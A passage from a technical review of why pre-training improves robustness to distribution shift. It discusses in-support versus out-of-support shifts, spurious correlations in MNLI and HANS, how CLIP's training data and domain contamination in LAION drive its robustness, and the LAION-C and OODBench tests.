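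Two models with different initial weights therefore end up making the same predictions on every input in W_ref, and can differ only on inputs that lie at least partly outside it. For this simple model, pre-training can help with some out-of-support shifts but not with a shift that stays within W_ref.

### An example with two features

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂. In the task data, x₁ is +1 or −1, x₂ is always 0, and the label matches the sign of x₁ in 88% of cases. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals this frequency, so training sets the weight w₁ to ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, w₂ keeps its initial value.

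One model starts with w₂ = 0, and another starts with w₂ = +1 from pre-training. They make the same predictions on the task data. For a new input (1, 1), whose true label is positive, their scores are 2 and 3, which give the positive label probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. The second model is more confident in the right answer because its pre-training data contained information about x₂ that the task data lacked.

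Both models classify that input correctly, so pre-training does not improve accuracy on it. It could improve accuracy on inputs where the two features have opposite signs. For the input (−1, 1), again with a positive label, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.27, so both models are wrong. Pre-training would have to produce a w₂ greater than 2 to outweigh the first feature. With w₂ = 3, for instance, the probability is 0.73.

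In an in-support shift, by contrast, x₂ stays at 0. If x₁ was a spurious feature and its sign now matches the label in only 12% of cases, accuracy falls from 88% to 12% for both models, regardless of w₂.

### Four artificial shifts

To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each kind. A tint here mixes 75% of each pixel's original value with 25% of some colour.

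| Shift | Kind | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In-support | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour |
| Label shift | In-support | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the other 500 supply 80% | The proportions are reversed |
| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | No tint | All have a random colour |
| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright | Upside down |

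For the baseline, they trained a vision transformer from scratch on each reference set and measured its accuracy at different stages of training. The resulting points formed a line. They then fine-tuned CLIP and AugReg, two pre-trained transformers of the same size. The pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness on both in-support shifts, but a lot on both out-of-support shifts. Since all the networks were of the same type and size, a better design is unlikely to explain this robustness.

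The result applies to models that have adapted fully to the task data. The experiments used the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the best accuracy on the reference distribution. With very small steps or few passes through the data, however, CLIP kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint, because fine-tuning had barely changed a model that could already do the task. Such models were generally less accurate on both the reference and the shifted images. This agrees with the theorem, which describes the end of training. Before then, the initial weights can still affect predictions inside W_ref.

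Cohen-Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the two biases. Effective robustness stayed close to zero except when 90% of the training images had their class's own colour, in which case pre-training helped. They attribute this to randomly tinted images being so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support.

That explanation draws the boundary rather loosely. One tenth of ImageNet's training images is still about 128 per class, which is not a tiny number. The paper's own example of an in-support shift, with indoor cats and outdoor dogs, also has a 90% correlation. The benefit of pre-training seems to change gradually as counterexamples become rarer, and it may begin well before they disappear.

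### Natural test sets divided by support

Natural test sets usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images. Some sketches are almost photographic, for example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore divided three of them into an in-support and an out-of-support part. For each test set they fine-tuned a large CLIP model to distinguish its images from ImageNet's, and used the model's output to estimate how much more probable each image was under one distribution than the other:

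p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref|x) / p(shift|x)] × [p(shift) / p(ref)]

Here p(ref|x) is the model's estimated probability that image x came from ImageNet, and the last factor corrects for the number of images from each source. An image with a ratio of at least 0.2 counted as in-support.

Suppose the model judges a photograph from ImageNetV2 equally likely to have come from ImageNet or ImageNetV2, which gives odds of 1. The comparison used 100,000 ImageNet images and only 10,000 from ImageNetV2, so the odds are multiplied by 10,000/100,000 to correct for the difference in size. The resulting ratio is 0.1, which is low enough for the photograph to count as out-of-support.

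| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very low on both parts |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Low on the in-support part, much higher on the other |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Low on the in-support part, much higher on the other |

The out-of-support images were also harder, which leaves more lost accuracy to recover. To control for this, the researchers measured each image's difficulty by the share of baseline models that got it wrong, then reweighted the out-of-support images to match the in-support images in difficulty. The pre-trained models' advantage on the out-of-support parts of ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R shrank but was still much larger than on the in-support parts.

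The in-support parts are small. The one for ImageNet Sketch has 162 images, so a model's accuracy on it has a standard error of up to about 4 points.

A bigger weakness is that the ratio measures how much rarer an image is in the reference data, not whether it could occur there. In the cats-and-dogs example, indoor dogs are nine times as common in the shifted photographs as in the reference ones, so their ratio is 0.11. The method would label them out-of-support, although the example is meant to illustrate an in-support shift. This matters little for cartoons and sketches, most of which clearly differ from ImageNet photographs, but it would matter for a test set built around a spurious feature.

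The method puts four fifths of ImageNetV2's photographs in the out-of-support part, which is odd because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the two parts difficult to tell apart by eye. The CLIP model may have detected faint traces of how the photographs were collected or processed, which need not make an object harder to recognise. The researchers suggest that accuracy falls on ImageNetV2 because it has more hard examples of familiar kinds. If so, it contains no unfamiliar material for pre-training to help with. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so ImageNetV2 is at best compatible with their account and adds little support to it.

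### Deep networks are not linear

In logistic regression the features are fixed, and training on the task data cannot change the weights outside W_ref. A deep network also learns its features, so fine-tuning on daytime photographs changes the same weights it will use on night-time ones, and this can damage what pre-training provided. The starting point can also affect behaviour on familiar inputs, because a deep network can usually fit the same training data in many ways.

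The theorem implies that initial weights make no difference within the support of the task data, so a pre-trained model and one trained from scratch should be equally accurate on ordinary test data. This is false for deep networks, where the pre-trained model is often much more accurate. The experiments account for this difference by measuring effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's reference accuracy predicts. They therefore support a weaker claim, that pre-training gives no protection against in-support shifts beyond what comes from making the model a better classifier.

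The assumption that the loss has a minimum is also doubtful, since large networks can often fit every training label. In the two-feature example, suppose the label always matched the sign of x₁. Then w₁ would grow for as long as training continued while w₂ stayed fixed, so pre-training would have less and less influence on the prediction for an input such as (−1, 1). The theorem may therefore overstate how much of the pre-trained behaviour remains on new inputs.

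Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem as motivation and call their conclusion a rule of thumb, so most of its support has to come from the experiments.

### Studies that report broader benefits

Several larger comparisons found that pre-training helps with spurious correlations too. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. They controlled the attributes of the training images, such as the colour of a shape the model had to name. In one kind of shift the colour was correlated with the shape, in another some colours were rare, and in a third some colours were missing. The test images contained every combination of shape and colour equally often.

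Pre-training on ImageNet was the most consistent method when some attribute values were rare in the training data, and among the best when they were missing. It also regularly raised accuracy under a spurious correlation, but generating extra training images with the attribute changed worked better. The benefit was unreliable on the two realistic datasets, Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals) and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras), where other methods did best on unseen hospitals and camera locations. Both are out-of-support shifts, so pre-training is not guaranteed to help with unfamiliar inputs.

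Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended this approach to several shifts at once, evaluating 26 methods and over 100,000 models. In the training sets with spurious correlations, 1% of the images were counterexamples. Every method they trained both with and without pre-training did better with it. Pre-training raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% across all the shifts they constructed, and from 53.9% to 61.6% on three real-world datasets. They also found that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with the others, which seems to contradict the idea that pre-training deals with one kind of failure and not another.

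Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. Wiles and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues compared accuracy on shifted data, not effective robustness. A network that is better at recognising shapes will score higher under nearly every shift, including a spurious correlation. The 2019 experiment with rare classes can be read the same way. Pre-training cut the error rate by about two thirds on its test, which was a label shift because it counted all classes equally. This result can be consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pre-training gave no effective robustness to label shift.

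Someone choosing a model for a known shift should care about its accuracy under that shift, whatever the reason for it, but effective robustness is more useful for finding out whether a particular weakness is still present.

One of Jeon and colleagues' results fits the narrower account well. Most fine-tuned pre-trained networks did worse than zero-shot models such as CLIP under shifts that included a spurious correlation, but most did better under the other constructed shifts. The zero-shot models were not trained on the biased task data, so we would expect this pattern if those data caused the remaining errors.

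The choice of pre-trained model can also matter a lot on biased data. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,330 fine-tuning runs, some of them on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a spurious feature. On Waterbirds, a vision transformer had a worst-group accuracy of 76.3% after pre-training on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and 88.5% after pre-training on the full ImageNet collection. For a ResNet-50, the same change raised it only from 80.7% to 82.9%.

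This is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks. Liu and colleagues had no models trained from scratch, so there is no baseline trend. They also drew equally from all four combinations of bird and background during training, which removes the correlation between the two. The remaining problem is learning to recognise waterbirds on land from 56 photographs, and better features from pre-training should help with that.

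### Learning from a few counterexamples

The strongest challenge comes from language models. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues studied MNLI, a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). In the training data, the second sentence usually follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists."

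They ran a similar test on paraphrases, training on questions from Quora (QQP) and testing on PAWS, in which swapping words changes the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
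| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, BERT Base was at chance without pre-training and well above it with pre-training. Higher general accuracy does not seem to fully explain this gain. An older network, ESIM, scored 78.1% on MNLI, about 10 points more than BERT trained from scratch, but was still at chance on HANS. The gain from pre-training looks like effective robustness to a spurious correlation, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

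Tu and colleagues traced the gain to rare counterexamples. MNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, yet the second does not follow. To test whether these pairs mattered, they took all the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow and removed them in order, starting with those that shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop.

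Pre-training gave little or no benefit on PAWS. QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and the PAWS sentences are longer and more complex. Models trained directly on examples like those in each test quickly reached 100% on HANS, but needed nearly 12,000 examples to reach around 90% on PAWS.

Longer fine-tuning helped as well. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. In the tint experiments, longer training instead removed CLIP's advantage. The difference makes sense if CLIP began with a good solution that it could lose, whereas BERT still had to learn the task, including its rare cases.

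Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from the task data, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is what it helps with. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that a shift with very few counterexamples is close to out-of-support, so a pre-trained model can extrapolate from those few, as with the 90% tint. That explains the gain on HANS, but not why the gain disappeared when the counterexamples were removed. Their removal moved HANS even closer to out-of-support, where by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' reasoning pre-training should still have helped.

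The two-feature example suggests how to reconcile the results. The input (−1, 1) is new, but it contains a familiar feature that points to the wrong answer, and a modest contribution from pre-training cannot outweigh that feature. HANS sentences are similar because their shared words are a strong but misleading signal. An upside-down photograph contains no such signal, so pre-training has less to outweigh. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, pre-training helps most with unfamiliar inputs when training on the task data has not already made the model confident in a wrong answer.

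How much pre-training helps depends on more than how rare the counterexamples are. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so blond men are rare counterexamples, like those in MNLI. Pre-training did not make up for their rarity, and a CLIP model that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise blond hair had very little effective robustness. The number of counterexamples a pre-trained model needs seems to depend on how hard the pattern is to learn and how strongly the rest of the task data favour the shortcut.

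## How the contents of the pre-training data determine robustness

A pre-trained model may recognise sketches because it generalises from photographs, or because its pre-training data included many sketches. Hendrycks and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in 2020 with ImageNet-R, their test set of cartoons, origami and other renditions. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet misclassified 57.5% of the renditions. The same architecture misclassified 24.2% after pre-training on about a billion Instagram images, with users' hashtags as labels, and fine-tuning on ImageNet. But Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has many renditions, so Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they could not tell, without examining the training images, whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for this model.

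CLIP raised the same question a year later. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected to replicate the original, while OpenAI's CLIP lost about 6. CLIP also did much better on sketches and renditions. OpenAI did not release the training images, so other researchers looked for the cause of this robustness by training their own CLIP models on public data.

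### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of those images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching images with their own captions and separating them from other captions.

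They ruled out the number of images because, in earlier work, more images of the same kind had moved models along the trend line but not off it.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used the addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images, and called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. The text included the name of the image's class in 94% of cases.

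They then trained one set of networks on these images with captions, as CLIP does, and another set with ordinary class labels. The best caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and the label-trained one reached 48.7%. On most of the shifted tests, both kinds followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

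CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, whose images come from Flickr, are more robust than ImageNet models. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tested whether a model could get the same benefit from the images with almost no text. They started with a network trained on the images alone through SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar.

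The other two candidate explanations, prompts and contrastive training, also failed. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some wordings raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it less accurate. Mixing its answers with random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods that use no captions had little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web images without paying anyone to label them.

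The comparison on ImageNet-Captions is strong evidence about captions because the images were identical. It is weaker evidence about which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of CLIP's data, but their experiments mostly compare ImageNet with YFCC, which differ in many respects besides diversity.

### Combining data sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, extended the comparison to six sources of captioned images: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (from unspecified web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock (a stock image seller) and WIT (from Wikipedia). They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on 5 to 15 million pairs from each source and tested them zero-shot.

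No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet Sketch, while those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's household objects. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than those trained on the other three sources. All six sources produced the same trend on ImageNetV2's ordinary photographs. These results may reflect the kinds of image each source contained. Shutterstock sells many illustrations, for example, and RedCaps comes from Reddit, where users often post casual photographs of things in their homes.

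Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and compared them with models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. The mixture's trend line lay between the other two, and moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Using all 30 million pairs did not raise the line above that of the better source.

Averaging the outputs of a model trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION gave results on the same line as training a single model on an equal mixture of the two datasets. Developers can use this to estimate how a new data source would affect robustness before retraining on the combined data.

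Nguyen and colleagues conclude that adding a weaker source dilutes the robustness that a better one provides. This applies only to effective robustness. A model trained on more data may still be more accurate on sketches in absolute terms, because it moves further along its line. Dilution is therefore a reason to choose sources carefully, but not necessarily to train on less data.

### Removing the images closest to the test

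CLIP may be robust because its training data included the test images or near copies of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

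One way to measure the similarity of two images is to compare the directions of their CLIP vectors, with a score of 1 for the same direction. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly recognised 35% of the sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data. This correlation does not prove that the similar training images caused the higher accuracy, since common objects drawn in a common way may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match.

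The researchers therefore removed images and retrained the model. Deleting only exact copies would have been a weak test, so they used ImageNet as the standard. If s(t, x) is the similarity between a test image t and a training image x, they deleted x from the LAION data whenever

s(t, x) > the highest similarity between t and any ImageNet training image

for any t in the test set. Suppose the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. Every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is then deleted, whether or not it is a copy. Afterwards, the LAION data contain nothing closer to the test than ImageNet does.

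To save computing time, they used a version of LAION-400M from which they had removed redundant images, leaving about 200 million. They added ImageNet's training images to it. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Without images close to ImageNet Sketch (8.3 million removed) | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
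| Without images close to any of six test sets (12.4 million removed) | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Removing the images closest to the sketches from the pre-training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet Sketch by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would score only about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP still had an advantage of about 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness, and that CLIP probably learns more general features from a large and varied dataset.

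Another result from the same study is harder to fit with that conclusion. A model trained on only the 100 million images most similar to the six test sets scored about as well as one trained on all 200 million.

### Removing a whole domain

Deleting every training image close to a test sketch still leaves other sketches in the data. ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include giraffes, for example, so a drawing of a giraffe may not be close enough to any test image to be deleted. From thousands of such drawings, a model can learn how a few lines on white paper represent an animal's legs or fur. If it has also seen photographs of dogs, it may then recognise a drawing of a dog without having seen such a drawing before. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility themselves in 2023, writing that removing a whole domain would require a very accurate classifier for it and that it was unclear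 where the boundaries of a domain such as "sketches" should lie.

A year later, some of the same researchers built such a classifier (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They call the problem domain contamination, meaning that the pre-training data contain images of the same kind as those in a supposedly out-of-distribution test set, even if none is a duplicate.

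They separated natural images from renditions by texture. Images that keep the fine texture of the real object, mainly photographs, count as natural. Those with flat or simplified texture, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, count as renditions. Images with elements of both or neither are ambiguous, such as a photograph of a tattoo that shows much of the surrounding arm. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images this way. Two others later relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of these.

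The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The best classifier for natural images was a fine-tuned CLIP model. The best one for renditions used the probability ratio that Cohen-Wang and colleagues had used to divide test sets by support. The researchers wanted clean datasets more than complete ones, so they required 98% of the images each classifier accepted in a tuning set to be correct. At that setting, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions.

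The classifiers produced two new datasets from the LAION data: LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The researchers left out the remaining 64% as uncertain. At their ordinary, less strict settings, the classifiers classified about 14% of the LAION data as renditions, compared with 1.2% of ImageNet's training set.

The 2023 experiment removed every image close to the six test sets, but the classifiers also showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. That is about 12 million images, or roughly three quarters of the clear renditions in the original data.

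### Training without renditions

The researchers then trained four CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images. One was trained only on LAION-Natural. For two others, they replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images with renditions. The fourth was trained on a random sample of the LAION data. The researchers tested the models on ImageNet, its shifted versions and DomainNet, which covers about 345 kinds of object in six styles. Many of these test sets contained images of the wrong kind, so they used their classifiers to clean them as well. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they labelled by hand, for instance, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets in per cent.

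| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million images replaced with renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million images replaced with renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing 13 million natural images in the training data with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The model trained without renditions scored 21.98% on the original, uncleaned rendition tests, but stray photographs in those tests inflated its score.

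This comparison is more informative than the one with random LAION images because a random sample contains both renditions and many ambiguous images, while LAION-Natural contains neither. In the mixed datasets, the main change is that renditions replace natural images. The renditions may also show different objects, which the researchers did not control for, but accuracy on natural images stayed nearly constant, which suggests that this made little difference.

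The effect was also stable across dataset sizes. On most of the rendition tests, models trained on 4 to 57 million natural images, with no renditions, were only about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random samples of the same size. On natural images the ratio was about 1 or higher. In effective robustness, the models trained without renditions matched other CLIP models on natural shifts such as ObjectNet but were much closer to ordinary ImageNet models on sketches and renditions.

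The score of 17.81% shows real transfer from photographs to renditions, since random guessing among hundreds of classes would score below 1%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that web-scale training gives only an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation, if they mean that nothing transfers between domains. However, part of the score may come from renditions that the classifier missed. If they made up even 1% of LAION-Natural, there would be more than half a million of them.

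The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, but they don't have to be close matches. It generalises much better from drawings of some objects to drawings of others than from photographs to drawings. This also helps explain why pre-training improves robustness to out-of-support shifts such as sketches, since a model pre-trained on LAION has already seen millions of renditions.

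It is less certain that the result holds for the largest current models. The Perception Encoder models were trained on nearly a hundred times as many images as LAION-Natural contains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the ratio hardly changed as their datasets grew, but nobody can repeat the experiment at that scale without access to the training images. They also studied only one pair of domains, which they chose partly because people can usually tell a photograph from a drawing. Differences between hospitals or between decades would be harder to label.

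### How many renditions a model needs

The random LAION sample in the last experiment contained only about 4.5 to 8 million renditions, plus an unknown number of ambiguous images, yet the model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the one whose training data had 13 million. A modest share of renditions in the training data seems to provide most of the benefit.

Natural images also improve accuracy on the rendition tests, but much less efficiently than renditions do. When the researchers added renditions to natural-image sets of different sizes, models trained with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on these tests. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, but the gains quickly diminished.

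*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports two different ranges for the mixture of natural images and renditions that gives the best average accuracy over both domains. A figure caption gives the range as one to three renditions per natural image, but the main text gives it as one to three natural images per rendition. The ranges overlap only at equal numbers, so that is the only ratio the paper clearly supports.

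The accuracies in the table do not show which ratio of natural images to renditions is best. Going from 13 to 16 million renditions raised the average accuracy over the two domains from 39.9% to 40.3%, but even the second mixture has about 2.6 natural images per rendition, so the best mixture could have either more natural images than renditions or fewer. The researchers had only 16 million renditions, so they could test an equal mixture only up to about 32 million images. The average also gives the two domains equal weight, so the best ratio for a model in use would depend on how often its inputs are renditions.

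### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C has a similar problem. Its artificial corruptions were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but the web has many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images. (This is not the Li group that studied ImageNet-A, but it includes two of the LAION-Natural researchers.) A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it saw many such images in training.

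Li and colleagues responded with six distortions so artificial that even a web crawl should contain few examples. They applied each at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 test images. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or bottle, so that people can also do it. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

They tested 58 vision models on the full set, and the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it. For comparison, 19 students sat in a dark room, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student did 600 trials, making 11,400 in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels, for a standard ResNet-50 and for the best of the main models and the best student on each distortion.

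| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | Best model | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of a similar colour | 28.0 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 18.8 | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 20.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a chessboard pattern | 23.4 | 98.6 | 63.4 |
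| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 21.2 | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other photographs | 7.0 | 53.4 | 35.7 |

The best single model, a very large transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best students' scores averaged 55.2%, and the average student scored 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at recognising distorted images.

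These results are the best evidence that large models can succeed on kinds of image they have not already seen. The models had probably never been trained on photographs redrawn in bent vertical strokes, yet the best of them did about as well as the best people. They therefore seem to have learned something general enough to handle an unfamiliar distortion. CLIP models trained without renditions did badly on drawings, but the LAION-C test differed in what was unfamiliar. Its pictures are all distorted versions of ImageNet photographs, and most of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so for those models probably only the distortion was new.

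It is uncertain how unfamiliar the distortions are. Li and colleagues measured a distance between the typical features of LAION images and those of each benchmark. It was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports their claim that LAION-C is less familiar. They also argue that LAION-C must be less familiar because models perform worse on it. This is weaker evidence, because a picture can also be hard to recognise when little of the object is left, and they chose the intensities so that either people or a standard model would be reduced to guessing at the highest level.

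Training may also have prepared some models for certain distortions. EVA's pre-training included predicting hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may explain why models cope so well with shapes and stickers. It would not explain the best checkerboard score, which came from a version of OpenAI's CLIP.

The models may also succeed in ways that people would not. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models identify it from scraps of background. To compare the mistakes of people and models, they used

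κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a model are each right 60% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the images. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The models' values did not rise above about 0.45, similar to those of older models, so higher accuracy had not made their mistakes much more like people's.

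Li and colleagues also tested how much exposure helps by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on about 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The distorted pictures therefore contain much more usable information than models extract when they have not been trained on the distortion. LAION-C will lose its value as a test if developers train on its distortions, so Li and colleagues ask them not to.

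### Unfamiliar objects for vision-language models

Developers of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, rarely publish all of the models' training data. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, therefore tried to find out-of-distribution examples without looking for new classes or styles. They argue that training on captions teaches a model mostly about the main subject of each picture. They define an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form.

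Lin and colleagues took photographs from two general collections, COCO and LVIS, and two sets of street scenes for self-driving research, nuScenes and Cityscapes. People had already labelled the objects in all four. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each label matched its image, and each model flagged a label if it scored below 0.05 or lower than another label. In a street scene with a pedestrian carrying a handbag, "car" might score well and "handbag" badly, so "handbag" would be flagged. Labels flagged by only one model formed the simple set, and those flagged by both formed the hard set. After checking samples by hand and reducing the numbers, they had about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard items.

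The models had to identify whether each image contained the object. Each question also had a version about whether the object was absent, so a model could not do well by always answering yes. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the ten models.

| Model | Ordinary items | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
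| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 92.73 | 68.65 | 66.26 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 90.67 | 73.01 | 66.77 |
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |

All ten models did much worse on the flagged objects, and nine did worse on the hard set than on the simple one. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items to 78.13%. Counting was harder still, and GPT-4o's counting accuracy fell from 48.26% on ordinary items to 36.00% on the hard set.

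These failures matter for a system that has to notice every pedestrian, but they are weak evidence about distribution shift. A handbag in the corner of a street photograph is a familiar object that is hard to see, and small or half-hidden objects are common in web images. The selection also resembles the filtering behind ImageNet-A, because it keeps objects that particular models score badly. Some of the models tested, such as LLaVA-NeXT, use CLIP to process images and probably share its weaknesses. When Lin and colleagues repeated the selection with other scoring models, the results for four vision-language models changed by at most about 2 points. But those scoring models also work by matching images with text, so they may have similar weaknesses.

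Lin and colleagues offer separate evidence that the items are out-of-distribution. For open models, they selected similar items from training images, looked for matches in the models' training data, and report negligible overlap for 49 of 50 models. For closed models such as GPT-4o, their evidence is the fall in accuracy and its similarity to the fall in open models. This is nearly circular, because a hard test would lower accuracy in both kinds of model even if its contents were familiar. Even for open models, a lack of matching pairs does not rule out thousands of other pictures with small, half-hidden handbags. Settling the question would require counting such pictures in the training data, as was done for renditions in LAION.

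## How bias in pre-training data reaches the fine-tuned model

A model that learns to recognise drawings from web data can also learn misleading patterns from the same data. Such a bias affects a fine-tuned model's answers only if the model learns it during pre-training, retains it after fine-tuning, and later receives inputs that trigger it. In experiments, some biases have disappeared at each of these stages, and others have persisted through all three.

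### Common and rare classes in web data

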